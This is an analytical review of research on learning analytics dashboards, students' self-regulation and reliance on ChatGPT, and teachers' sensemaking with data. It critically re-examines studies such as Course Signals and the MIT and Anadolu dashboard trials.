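The experiment in *Students' Use of a Learning Analytics Dashboard and Influence of Reference Frames* (2025) required 88 students to set themselves a goal after using a dashboard. Four weeks later, 77% reported that they had reached it. Only one group had seen a comparison with peers, but this made no difference to how specific or difficult students' goals were, or to how motivated they felt. None of these three factors predicted who would reach their goal.

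The 77% is encouraging, but it may be weak evidence that the dashboard helped. Everyone in the experiment used it, so we can't know how many students would have attained a goal they had set without it. The students also chose their own goals and judged whether they had succeeded. A student who resolves to review their lecture notes every Friday may do so because they made that resolution, regardless of which chart they saw first.

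*Supporting students' self-regulated learning of study behaviour*, a Utrecht dissertation completed in October 2025, looked at longer use. Students used the dashboard mostly to monitor themselves and did not go on to set goals. Using it did not change their study behaviour. The dissertation suggests this may be because students put relatively little effort into using it, and proposes testing whether an automatic prompt to set a goal would help. This is worth trying because students who had to set a goal in the previous experiment mostly reported attaining it. But the two studies also differed in other ways, and self-reported attainment over four weeks is a much easier test than a lasting change in study behaviour.

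### Does following a hint count as self-regulation?

A student who does exactly what the dashboard suggests may still not be regulating their own learning. Suppose two students get a hint to review their answers. One rereads all ten because she was told to. The other remembers that she tends to lose marks on definitions, so she checks her three definition answers against the textbook and leaves the rest. Both might write "I will check my answers" in a written reflection, and the software might record a review for both.

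In terms of the COPES model, the system has compared the first student's behaviour with a standard that the designers chose, found a shortfall and proposed an operation to correct it. She only has to decide whether to comply. This is still a choice, as Winne would say, but the student could make it without learning to notice the next problem herself. The second student has used the same hint to start her own evaluation. To tell the two students apart, researchers would need to see how they approach a quiz in another course, where no hint appears.

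However, a student's own plan may show no more self-regulation than a borrowed one if it is vague. The control group in the German study wrote more about planning and reflection without receiving any hints, which shows more initiative. But a student who resolves to "plan better" without deciding what to do and when has not regulated their learning much either. Beginners may also need to borrow a strategy before they can judge when to use it.

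Inge Molenaar, who studies adaptive learning technology at Radboud University, has proposed a framework for describing how a learner and a system divide this work. It separates monitoring (noticing how learning is going) from control (changing something as a result). *FLoRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a platform for studying and supporting self-regulated learning, lists the framework's four levels. The last column of the table gives an invented quiz example for each level.

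| Level | Monitoring | Control | What the learner knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | System | System, extensively | That the system is regulating | The system selects every exercise |
| Co-regulation | System | System, in small steps | How the system monitors and controls | The system makes the next question slightly easier and explains why |
| Shared regulation | System | Learner, with suggestions from the system | How the system monitors | The system suggests reviewing the answers, and the learner decides |
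| Self-regulation | Learner | Learner | Their own reasons | The learner notices a weak answer and checks it |

Two of the names are confusing, because in Molenaar's co-regulation and shared regulation the learner's partner is a machine, not another person.

The German dashboard comes closest to shared regulation, since it monitored the students and left it to them to act. But shared regulation also requires students to understand the monitoring. They would need to know, for instance, that a low planning score was based on their visits to assignment pages and the date of the first visit, and did not count a timetable on their kitchen wall. Without that knowledge, they can follow or ignore the suggestion but have little basis for challenging it.

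Molenaar (2021) calls handing regulation to a system "offloading" and returning it to the learner "onloading". Her reasons for returning it are deeper learning now and better learning in future. Her project developed the idea for children using adaptive practice software. *Hybrid Human-AI Regulation*, a report on the project from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, notes that self-regulation skills start to develop in primary school and that most learners need help with them. The system is therefore meant to help a lot at first and hand over control as the learner's skills grow.

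Accounts differ on where this transfer should end. Li and colleagues also describe a gradual return of control to the learner, but they name fully autonomous AI regulation, in which the system adjusts its support to each learner's progress, as their platform's final goal. These goals seem incompatible. If one purpose is for learners to learn to regulate their own work, a system that permanently does the monitoring for them fails at that purpose, even if their work improves.

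The German study shows how easily a system can stay at one level. More students received the hint about reviewing answers after the third unit than after the first. A design based on transfer might instead have asked students in the third unit to judge how well they had checked their answers before showing them the score.

*AI as a co-regulator* (2026) similarly argues that self-regulation grows out of moments when learners notice a gap between what they wanted and what they have produced, and have to decide what to do about it. It calls these moments "productive metacognitive friction". If software closes the gap before the learner notices it, the work goes smoothly but the learner gets no practice in regulating. Difficulty is productive when it is well timed, the learner can interpret it, and it relates to a goal they accept. An unexplained jump in the level of an exercise is not productive,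 because the learner has to work out what the software is doing instead of what is wrong with their own understanding.

One of the article's examples is a writing coach that lets students choose among three kinds of help. The lightest is a question, such as which part of the argument the student wants to clarify next. The second is suggested strategies, such as outlining, and the third is detailed guidance on structure. Students can move between them or decline help. The article also proposes watching for "initiative drift", in which learners gradually let the system make decisions they used to make themselves.

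The proposal is theoretical and has no new data. Its central distinction would also be hard to apply in advance, since the same question about an argument could help one student think and leave another stuck the night before a deadline. Letting students choose their level of help partly solves this, but a student who wants to finish quickly may always choose the most help. Initiative drift would be easier to test, because researchers could follow the same students over a term and record who makes the first move.

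### ChatGPT and "metacognitive laziness"

Chatbots make the question more pressing because they can take over the work as well as the monitoring. *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (Fan and colleagues, 2024) studies this and uses the phrase to describe learners who depend on AI, hand over monitoring and evaluating to it, and connect these processes less well with the task.

Their experiment took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2023, with 117 university students who spoke English as a second language. The students had two hours to read source texts and write an essay in English about education in 2035. They then had one hour to revise it under one of four randomly assigned conditions:

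- 35 students could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to give advice on the task without writing the essay.
- 25 could chat with a human expert in academic writing.
- 27 could request feedback from a set of writing-analytics tools on spelling, grammar, style, originality and structure.
- 30 had no support.

The ChatGPT group improved their essays most. On average, they gained 1.97 points more than the group without support, 2.12 more than the human-expert group and 2.20 more than the writing-tool group. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 3.86 points for the comparison with no support. Some students had pasted in example sentences from ChatGPT, so part of the gain may have come from the chatbot's writing.

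The four groups did not differ significantly in intrinsic motivation, in what they had learned about AI in education, or in how well they could apply it to questions about AI in healthcare. Better essays therefore did not come with a measurable advantage in knowledge. But students helped by the human expert showed no such advantage either, and an hour of revision may be too short to affect a ten-question test. The result is a good reason not to treat a better essay as evidence of learning, but it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone learn less.

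Evidence for laziness has to come from the process data, and these are mixed. Fan and colleagues logged clicks, typing and mouse movements and sorted them into processes such as planning, reading and evaluation. All three supported groups returned to the instructions and marking criteria more often than the group without support. None differed from that group in planning or monitoring, and only the students with the writing tools did more evaluation.

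Fan and colleagues were worried by the order of students' actions. Students in the ChatGPT group kept moving back and forth between the chatbot and their essay, while those with a human expert more often connected their revisions with the reading, and moved between checking the requirements and evaluating their work. This comparison is more informative than the one with students working alone, because both groups had someone or something to chat with. It is still open to doubt, because the software put every exchange with ChatGPT into a category called "other". A student who asked ChatGPT whether her second paragraph met the marking criteria was evaluating her essay, but the log would have recorded only that she had used the chatbot. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness.

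Later accounts sometimes claim more than the data support. In the experiment, the ChatGPT group opened the criteria more often than students without support, and motivation did not differ between the groups. Yet *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that students offloaded tasks such as reviewing the criteria, and that such offloading can stunt intrinsic motivation.

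Yan and colleagues also describe a study that comes closer to testing dependence. Undergraduates gave better feedback on their peers' work with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank when the researchers removed the assistance. A test like this would distinguish between the two students with the same hint. Much of the improvement depended on continued help, though a return to the starting level would not mean that students had lost a skill they had before.

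Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, finds the concept sharp but doubts that experiments of this kind can establish it. He argues that laziness and the loss of a skill develop over time, so a single researcher-designed task cannot reveal them. This seems right. A student who relies on ChatGPT for an hour in a laboratory, on an essay that does not count towards anything, may be making a sensible decision about effort. It would be more worrying if the same student could no longer plan an essay alone after two years of such use, and only a study that follows students over time could detect that.

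AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a six-item questionnaire meant to measure this tendency directly, which researchers in Hong Kong and Australia tested on 144 undergraduates in health-related subjects. Students with higher scores reported more disaffection, which includes boredom and only pretending to work, but neither more nor less engagement. The researchers adapted the items from an older questionnaire on avoiding work, for example by adding AI to a statement about choosing easy options, so the scale may mainly identify students who would have avoided effort anyway and now use AI to do it. Because all the answers come from one survey, they cannot show whether AI use reduces students' metacognition or attracts students who already did little of it.

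Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, looked instead at decisions during a task and whether teaching could change them. In a French school, 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, so the chatbot would probably give a generic or incomplete answer. Two days earlier, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised judging prompts and answers on unrelated tasks.

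Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their final answers were also modestly better. The two groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates, which suggests that the workshop had not just made pupils more suspicious of all prompts.

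The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. To protect privacy, they did not collect the conversations and relied on what pupils entered in an online form as they worked. The results cover one session two days after the workshop, so they cannot show whether the new habits lasted.

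Two hours of teaching was associated with a clear difference in how pupils used the chatbot, which counts against the idea that using one always makes pupils passive. Pupils' answers to general questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they managed the chatbot. Those questionnaires did not measure laziness, but the result is a reason to check the Hong Kong scale against what students do before a school uses it to identify those who rely on AI too much.

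## Does showing students these displays improve their learning?

For several years, the best-known evidence that such displays work came from Purdue University in Indiana. Its system, Course Signals, gave each student a red, yellow or green light showing their risk of doing badly in a course. An algorithm estimated this risk from the student's marks so far, effort on the course website, academic record and personal characteristics. Instructors chose when to run the algorithm, and sent students messages about what to change and where to get help.

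### Course Signals and the retention claim

In 2012, Purdue's Matthew Pistilli, Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Bethune reported in EDUCAUSE Review that students who had taken Signals courses were much more likely to stay at the university.

| Signals courses taken | Students | Retained after one year | Retained after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| One | 1,311 | 96.6% | 86.5% |
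| Two or more | 207 | 97.6% | 93.2% |

Purdue went further in a September 2013 press release, claiming that taking two Signals courses raised the six-year graduation rate by 21.48%, according to *Student retention software comes under microscope* (Straumsheim, 2013). Pistilli called two courses "the magic number" and suggested that students were more likely to change their habits after hearing the same advice from two instructors.

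Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology at Washington State University Vancouver, gave a simpler explanation in *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013), a post on his blog Hapgood. Students who drop out take fewer courses, so they have fewer chances to take one that uses Signals. Suppose a quarter of all courses use Signals. A student who takes four courses and leaves after one semester has a 26% chance of having taken at least two Signals courses (Caulfield's post gives 16%, apparently a slip), compared with 76% for a student who stays for the year and takes ten. The group with two or more Signals courses would therefore contain few dropouts even if the lights did nothing.

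e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* describes how Alfred Essa, then at the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, turned this argument into a simulation. His simulated students received chocolates at random instead of taking Signals courses. Those who received more chocolates stayed at the university at higher rates, but only because students who stay longer have more chances to receive them.

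Another part of Caulfield's argument is weaker. Among students who entered in 2007, those with one Signals course stayed far more often than those with none, but two years later this difference had disappeared. Caulfield thought his model predicted this, because as more courses adopted Signals, even dropouts would typically have taken one Signals course. But if p is the share of courses that use Signals, a student who takes n courses has odds of n × p/(1 − p) of taking exactly one rather than none. Whatever p is, those odds are 2.5 times as high with ten courses as with four, so in this model students with one Signals course should still have stayed more often than those with none.

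Something else must have closed the gap. Pistilli and colleagues mention that Signals ran mostly in large introductory courses, which many students skipped because they arrived with credit for them. As more of these courses adopted Signals, the students who had taken no Signals course may increasingly have been the best-prepared ones. That would also make the comparison unfair, but this time to Signals.

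Purdue could have checked for the main problem Caulfield raised by comparing only students who had completed their first year with a full course load. Pistilli defended the original work as "a straightforward analysis of retention rates", which was accurate but did not answer the criticism. The error mattered beyond Purdue because Blackboard and Desire2Learn, which sell learning platforms, had modelled their own warning systems on Signals.

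The criticism did not affect Purdue's results for grades within a course. Pistilli and colleagues compared Signals courses with an earlier semester of the same course under the same professor. The share of students earning an A or B rose from 56% to 65% in psychology, and from 30% to 57% in statistics. These results are more promising, but the two semesters had different students and perhaps different exams. An instructor who starts sending warnings may also change the course in other ways. Caulfield added in *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013) that students might have earned better grades in Signals courses by taking time away from their other courses.

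### Users and non-users

Many later studies compare students who used a dashboard with students who did not. This comparison is misleading because of self-selection. Students who open a dashboard are often the ones who also do the reading and start their assignments early, so they would probably get better marks even without it.

Students who choose to open a dashboard can score higher than those who don't even if the dashboard has no effect, because they would have scored higher anyway. Suppose a university offers a useless dashboard to 1,000 randomly chosen students. The 300 who open it average 72 in the exam, and the 700 who ignore it average 62. Together, the 1,000 students average 65, the same as another 1,000 who had no access to the dashboard.

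Intention-to-treat analysis compares all the students who had access with all those who did not. Everyone stays in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Leaving out the 700 who ignored the dashboard would undo the randomisation, because nobody knows which students in the other group would have ignored it too.

In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Feedback and Intelligent Action Recommendations* (2021), Afzaal and colleagues compared 20 students who had used a dashboard between two quizzes with 20 who had not, and found a large difference in their scores. They selected the students at random from those who had completed every assessment, but they did not randomly assign who got a dashboard, so the users may have been stronger or more diligent from the start. The number of recommendations that students followed also correlated very strongly with their exam scores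 (r = 0.86). Following the advice may have helped, but students who follow more advice probably also study more in other ways.

### What the reviews found

Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2023), in *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?*, reviewed 38 studies of dashboards and converted their results, where possible, to a common measure called Cohen's d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual students vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.2, the average student with a dashboard would do better than about 58% of students without one. Afzaal and colleagues' result was 2.17, an implausibly large effect for any dashboard, which would put the average user ahead of 98% of non-users.

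Most effects on achievement were much smaller. Of 34 results from 22 studies, 14 were negligible and 12 were small, including one negative effect on vocabulary. Three were medium and five were large, but most of these came from comparisons that cannot isolate the dashboard's effect. Several compared students who used a dashboard more with those who used it less or not at all. In one study, the dashboard alerted a teacher, who then helped the students, so the result largely measures the teacher's help. In another, the comparison group worked with pen and paper, while the dashboard group also had educational software.

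Effects on participation were larger. Five of the nine studies that measured it found medium or large effects. Participation is closer to what dashboards display, and students can raise it without learning more. In one study of 47 students, those with a dashboard read on more days (d = 0.89), but their reading speed did not improve. The largest study in this group, with 3,188 learners, found a negligible effect on the number of quizzes submitted (d = 0.08).

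How closely a dashboard tracks what an exam tests may explain some of the differences between results. In the trial with 556 programming students, the effect was 0.48 on exercise grades but only 0.11 on the course grade.

The 38 studies reviewed by Kaliisa and colleagues provide only thin evidence that dashboards can improve academic achievement. Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that there is no such evidence, which goes slightly too far, since a few of the randomised trials they list did find gains. In one trial with 72 students, final grades rose by 0.49 standard deviations. They counted nine randomised trials, though their tables apply the label to more than nine and classify some studies inconsistently. They had hoped to combine the results into one estimate through a meta-analysis, but too few studies had similar designs and reported the necessary statistics.

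*A meta-analysis on the effect of learning analytics interventions* (Kokoç, Bütüner and Güler, 2025) is more favourable than the earlier evidence. It pooled 23 studies with 9,710 participants and found an average effect on academic performance of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.49), which suggests that learning analytics can help. However, it covers all kinds of learning analytics interventions, and the effects varied substantially with the type of intervention, the level of education and the learning environment. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a student would gain from a dashboard alone. Pooling the studies also does not remove self-selection from them.

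Interventions of this broader kind often include help from other people. *Learning analytics post entry*, a summary by TASO, a British centre that evaluates support for students in higher education, describes a randomised trial in which students at risk received notifications and encouragement to join a peer support community. Their grades were 6% higher than the control group's. In another system in the summary, teachers saw a traffic light for each student, congratulated those on green and invited those on red to a consultation. Test scores rose after the system was introduced. In both cases, the support could have contributed as much to the results as the data did.

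### The MIT trial

Two trials published in 2025 are larger than any that Kaliisa and colleagues listed. *Design Principles and Impact of a Learning Analytics Dashboard* reports one of them, by Borrella and Ponce-Cueto at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their trial used the pacing rule that labels learners as ahead, on target or behind.

The trial ran from April to August 2023 in an online course taken mostly by working professionals. Software randomly assigned each of the 8,745 learners to one of three groups when they enrolled. Two groups had a button that opened a dashboard. Both dashboards had the same charts, but one showed generic messages, such as "Think about what your goal is today", and the other showed messages tailored to the learner's pace. The control group had a similar button that led to a survey.

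Only learners who paid could take the graded assignments and the final exam and earn a certificate.

| | No dashboard | Generic messages | Personalised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners enrolled | 2,886 | 2,952 | 2,907 |
| Learners who paid | 452 (15.7%) | 462 (15.7%) | 527 (18.1%) |
| Average time in the course | 10.8 hours | 10.5 hours | 12.6 hours |
| Average grade of those who paid | 39% | 35% | 37% |

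Access to the personalised messages increased the share of learners who paid by about 2.5 percentage points. The dashboard with generic messages made no difference. The charts were identical, so the increase must have come from the personalised messages, either alone or combined with the charts.

Paying is a sign of commitment to the course, but it is not learning. Some of the messages also mentioned the certificate, including one that told learners who were ahead that keeping up their pace "will help you get your certificate". The messages may have worked partly as advertising for the paid track, so the result would be useful to the course provider but less interesting to a teacher.

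The effect on study time is doubtful. The personalised group studied longer on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Borrella and Ponce-Cueto reduced the influence of a few very active learners. Half the learners in each group spent less than half an hour in the course.

Grades did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is hard to interpret for the personalised messages because only paying learners had grades, and the messages had changed how many people paid. At the control group's rate, about 455 learners in the personalised group would have paid, so the messages apparently led about 72 more to pay. If these 72 were less prepared or less committed than the others, they would lower the average grade. An average of about 22% among them would account for the whole difference from the control group, even if the messages had no effect on learning.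 If they averaged less than that, the messages could have helped the other 455 without raising the group's average.

A safer comparison would use the share of all enrolled learners in each group who earned a certificate, because this can be measured for everyone, including those who never paid. The problem is less likely to distort the comparison between the generic dashboard and the control group, since the same share of each group paid. Learners with the generic dashboard had slightly lower grades, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

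### Which learners benefit?

A dashboard can benefit some learners even if the average result doesn't show it. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Learning Analytics Dashboards*, Ozturk, Schmucker and colleagues looked for differences between learners in the other large trial of 2025. The trial involved 26,753 learners in a 17-week online information technology course at Anadolu University in Türkiye. Half were randomly assigned to see a dashboard at the top of the course page with their activity, grades and personalised feedback.

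An earlier analysis of the same trial found that learners with the dashboard logged in more often, used more learning materials and got higher final scores. These differences were all statistically significant, as even tiny differences can be in a trial this large, but they were too small to matter much in practice.

To test whether the dashboard's effect differed between learners, Ozturk and colleagues used the regression Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T × X) + ε. Y is the outcome, such as the final grade, and ε is the part the model does not explain. T is 1 for learners who had the dashboard and 0 for the rest. X is 1 for learners with a certain characteristic, such as an above-average grade in the previous course. The estimated effect of the dashboard is β₁ for learners without the characteristic and β₁ + β₃ for those with it. The table gives the effects on the number of materials learners completed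 and on their final grade out of 100.

| Learners | Extra materials completed | Extra marks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower grade in the previous course | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Higher grade in the previous course | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Lower use of materials in the previous course | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Higher use of materials in the previous course | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Men | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Women | 2.7 | 1.0 |

In Ozturk and colleagues' study, only a learner's grade in the previous course clearly changed the effect on grades. Women and older learners used more materials, but their grades did not rise more than those of men or younger learners. The paper nevertheless concludes that women, older learners and those with low earlier grades benefited more.

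Larger increases in the use of materials did not correspond to larger gains in marks. Learners who had already used many materials increased their use most, but gained no more marks than the others. Learners with lower earlier grades gained more marks than those with higher ones, although the two groups increased their use of materials by almost the same amount. Lower-performing learners may have used the materials better, or had more room to improve. The log did not record work with downloaded files, so the count of materials used is incomplete.

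Ozturk and colleagues measured age in years, so β₁ in their age model is the dashboard's estimated effect on a learner aged zero. They treat its lack of significance as a sign that the effect was inconsistent, but that interpretation needs care. Their estimates put the effect at about 2.2 extra materials at age 25 and 3.4 at age 45.

Ozturk and colleagues suggest that the dashboard may help narrow gaps in performance. It probably did, but only slightly. Without the dashboard, learners with higher earlier grades finished about 24 marks ahead of the others, and the dashboard reduced this gap by 1.6 marks. A university might still think this worthwhile, since showing an existing dashboard to one more student costs little.

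### Did the displays fail, or did few students use them?

Intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of making a dashboard available to students. If many students never open it, this effect is smaller than the effect of using it. If the dashboard does nothing for students who ignore it, the average effect is the share of students who use it multiplied by the average effect on those users. An average gain of one mark could mean that every student used the dashboard and gained one mark, or that a fifth used it and gained five.

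Low use may explain some disappointing results. According to SoLAR's article on dashboard design, learners considered early dashboards useful and user-friendly but rarely used them consistently. In the MIT trial, learners had to click a button to see the dashboard, and half of them were barely in the course long enough to benefit from anything in it. Borrella and Ponce-Cueto did not record how often anyone opened the dashboard, so their results can't be used to calculate its effect on the learners who did.

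Low use cannot fully explain that trial's results, though. Enough learners read the personalised messages to raise the number who paid, and learners with generic messages had the same charts and button. If similar numbers opened both dashboards, the generic one failed to encourage payment even though people saw it. But the personalised messages may also have brought learners back to the dashboard more often, and the records that would show this are missing.

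The MIT trial also had too few graded learners to rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the personalised dashboard's effect on grades ran from about eight marks worse to three marks better, which includes the one-mark gain seen in the Turkish course. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other, even though only the Turkish one found a significant effect on grades.

Whether low use excuses a display's poor results depends on the decision being made. A university choosing whether to install an optional dashboard needs to know its effect on all the students offered it, including those who ignore it. If few students open it, it has failed as an optional tool, however good the charts are. A designer who could build the display into a weekly tutorial has more reason to care about its effect on students who use it.

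Future trials could estimate the dashboard's effect on students who open it by recording who does, then dividing the average effect across all students given access by the share who opened it. This works only if having access makes no difference to students who never open the dashboard. In the programming trial, the weekly emails may have affected those students too, in which case the estimate would include the emails' effect.

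Whether students open a dashboard may matter most for those who are struggling. In the Belgian study of invitations to a dashboard, students with low progress were much less likely to click through than those doing very well. If the same was true in the Turkish course, learners with lower earlier grades gained the most from the dashboard even though they were less likely to look at it, and those who did look gained more than the average of 2.2 marks.

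## How do teachers make sense of data about their students?

A student who never opens a dashboard may still benefit from one if a teacher reads it, works out what the data mean and offers help. Teachers usually know things about a class that the logs do not record, such as who was ill or which lesson went badly, and they use this knowledge to explain the data. It can also lead them to dismiss a correct output because it does not fit what they know.

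### From curiosity to a response

Wise and Jung (2019), in *Teaching with Analytics*, studied how five university instructors used a dashboard in their own courses. These five were the only instructors who used the dashboard in its first semester at New York University, according to Wise's talk the same year, *Designing Learning Analytics for Humans with Humans*. One page of the dashboard showed how often and for how long each student had opened each course resource, and another showed how the class had done on each quiz question.

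Wise and Jung started from a template based on earlier research, in which instructors ask questions, interpret the data, act, and check the result. But they found in interviews that instructors often began with a general curiosity and no specific question. Their questions emerged, or became more precise, as they looked at the data. For example, an instructor who vaguely wonders whether students are keeping up might notice that hardly anyone has opened the third reading, and only then ask why. The dashboard's designers had started from instructors' questions, so they had expected users to arrive with more definite aims than many had.

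Instructors interpreted data by reading it and explaining it. Reading means finding a pattern worth attention, which requires a reference point, such as a pass mark or last week's figure. Explaining means using knowledge of the course to say why the pattern matters. In Wise's diagram of the model, explaining includes triangulating (checking the pattern against other information about the students), putting the pattern in the context of the course, and attributing it to a cause. One theme from the interviews was that instructors made these attributions inconsistently. Instructors often reacted emotionally during both reading and explaining.

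Some instructors responded by helping the whole class or particular students, or by revising the course design. Others decided to wait and see, or reflected deeply on their teaching without changing anything yet. A study that counted only messages to students would miss both of these responses. Van Leeuwen, Teasley and Wise, in *Teacher and Student Facing Learning Analytics*, likewise treat acting on the data as a separate phase that raises its own problems.

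Checking the result is the least developed part of the model. Wise's list of interview themes has at least two for each of the other activities but none for checking. The list also includes a mismatch between the system's timing and the instructor's, and the view that analytics were useful but not essential. The model is based on only five instructors, all early users, so it is best taken as a list of things that can happen when someone teaches with data. It can't show how common they are.

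### One chart, two explanations

Two teachers can read a chart the same way but explain it differently. In an invented example, a maths class of 24 pupils takes a ten-mark quiz every week. The average stays at 7.5 for five weeks, then falls to 6.0 in week 6. Ruth and Daniel, who share the teaching of this class, both look at a chart of the averages.

| Step | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Is the class keeping up? | Is the class keeping up? |
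| Reading | The average is 1.5 marks below its usual level | The average is 1.5 marks below its usual level |
| Relevant knowledge | The class started a new topic that week, and several pupils looked lost | Eight pupils missed two lessons because of an orchestra trip |
| Explanation | The topic was too hard | The eight pupils missed the teaching |
| Response | Teach the topic again to everyone | Hold a catch-up session for the eight |

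Both teachers have read the chart correctly, and each explanation is reasonable given what that teacher knows. The pupils' individual scores would help to decide between the explanations. If the trip were the whole explanation, the other 16 pupils would still average 7.5, and the eight would have to average 3 to bring the class down to 6.0. If the topic was equally hard for everyone, both groups would average about 6. Both causes could also have contributed, with averages of, for example, 6.5 for the 16 and 5 for the eight.

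The chart of class averages shows none of this. The software could split the class into any two groups, but without Daniel's knowledge of the trip there would be no reason to choose this split. His knowledge suggests an explanation worth testing against the scores.

Some explanations might not occur to either teacher. The quiz may have been harder than usual, in which case it would be sensible to wait for the next one. Different pupils may also have taken it. If eight pupils who usually average 9 were absent on the day, the class average would fall from 7.5 to 6.75 without anyone doing worse. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (2026), a guide for teachers who use quiz reports to decide what to teach again, lists cohort matching among the established principles for reading them. Here that would mean comparing the same pupils in both weeks.

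Teachers may also differ in what they think data are for. Li, Jung and Wise (2025), in *How instructors use learning analytics*, asked 13 instructors with experience of analytics to think aloud, and found two profiles. Some mainly monitored engagement and performance to bring students into line with course expectations. Others tried to understand how students experienced their learning, so they could adapt the course to different needs and ways of studying. Given the week 6 chart, an instructor with the first profile might ask which pupils had stopped doing the work, while one with the second might ask what had been different about that week's lessons. More data would not necessarily lead them to agree, since they would be looking for different things.

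### What teachers draw on

Teachers and instructional coaches, who help teachers improve their lessons, can also see the same data differently because of their roles. *Making Sense of Sensemaking* (Campos, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) found this in interviews with middle-school maths teachers and coaches in four US school districts, who thought aloud while looking at a dashboard. With the week 6 chart, for instance, a coach who works with several classes might ask whether the other classes had dropped too, while a teacher might first think of particular pupils.

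Campos and colleagues found that emotional, analytical and intentional responses informed the educators' sensemaking. Ruth might feel alarmed by the drop, compare it with what happened when she last taught the topic, and resolve to look through the pupils' written work. Her alarm could affect which comparisons she makes, so emotion and interpretation aren't separate. Teachers may not carry out the intentions they express in a think-aloud session.

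Researchers disagree about how much the word "sensemaking" covers. Goffin and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 studies and found that some used it as a lens for studying data use in general, while others used it as a label for the small steps of analysis and interpretation. Lin and Chailis (2026) looked closely at these small steps in a study from Singapore, *Exploring Instructors' Interpretation Patterns with Feedback Dashboards*. They interviewed 13 university instructors, all with at least five semesters of teaching experience, while the instructors explored their own dashboards. The dashboards showed average ratings from students' evaluations of their teaching and a computer analysis of the themes and feelings in written comments. The instructors were interpreting judgements of themselves, which may have affected their explanations.

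Lin and Chailis counted how often the instructors drew on four kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of context, such as how the course was structured, came up 82 times, knowledge of students 53 times, and pedagogical and statistical knowledge 20 times each. Context and students together made up 77% of the total. Lin and Chailis also counted ten strategies for interpreting the data.

| Strategy | Occurrences |
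|---|---|
| Attributing a cause | 56 |
| Stating a personal stance | 51 |
| Recalling | 48 |
| Describing the data | 42 |
| Evaluating | 29 |
| Asking questions | 25 |
| Stating an intention or purpose | 19 |
| Taking another perspective | 14 |
| Comparing | 12 |
| Triangulating | 6 |

The instructors attributed causes about nine times as often as they triangulated. The 13 instructors triangulated only six times in total, so at least seven of them never did it. For example, an instructor might attribute a low rating to an awkward timetable without checking whether an earlier class with the same timetable had also given low ratings. That explanation could be correct or just a convenient excuse.

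The gap may exaggerate how uncritical the instructors were. Recalling a particular lesson can be an informal way of checking a figure, but it counted as a different strategy. The interviewers also asked whether the instructors were forming any hypotheses, which invites talk about causes. Two coders agreed at least 80% of the time on every strategy, but this is weaker evidence of reliability for triangulating, because coders who rarely use a code can agree very often anyway. The counts don't show whether any of the explanations were right. Lin and Chailis plan to study how the patterns relate to teaching decisions and evaluation scores.

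Earlier research by van Leeuwen and colleagues, which Lin and Chailis cite, divided teachers' noticing more simply into detecting salient data and interpreting them. The Singapore study adds detail about interpretation. It also suggests that training in statistics alone would leave out most of what instructors use when they explain a chart.

### Reading automated observations of a class

The data in these studies came from clicks, quizzes and surveys, but AlZoubi and Baran (2024), in *A Closer Look at Instructor Use and Sensemaking Processes of Analytics Dashboards*, studied instructors who received data about what happened in their classrooms. They recruited 15 engineering instructors at a public university in the American Midwest who were interested in active learning, in which students discuss, solve problems and otherwise take part instead of only listening. Two cameras recorded each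 classroom for four weeks, one facing the instructor and one facing the students. Software detected raised hands, body positions, movement and speech, and a dashboard displayed the results after each session.

The 11 instructors who took part in this stage described a cycle of inquiry, noticing and reflection. They began with questions about the session, such as whether they had done most of the talking. The display helped them notice moments they would not otherwise have remembered. One saw that students had kept their hands up longest in minute 20 and said, "I believe this is when I opened up for classroom discussion." The cameras recorded when this happened, but the instructor could not have explained it without remembering the session.

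None of the instructors who used the system had trouble reading the charts, which is unsurprising for engineers. But most recommended training in how to interpret the data, and some struggled to connect the figures with their teaching. This fits Wise and Jung's distinction between reading and explaining. The instructors also lacked reference points, because they did not know which numbers would indicate active learning. An instructor who learns that they spoke for 70% of a session cannot tell from that figure whether they talked too much, especially if the session introduced a new subject.

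All the instructors thought comparing their data with their colleagues' would help, but the Dutch students whom Jivet and colleagues surveyed ranked comparison with other students last. One of the instructors, though, wanted to see examples of good teaching and discuss them with others, which is different from learning one's rank.

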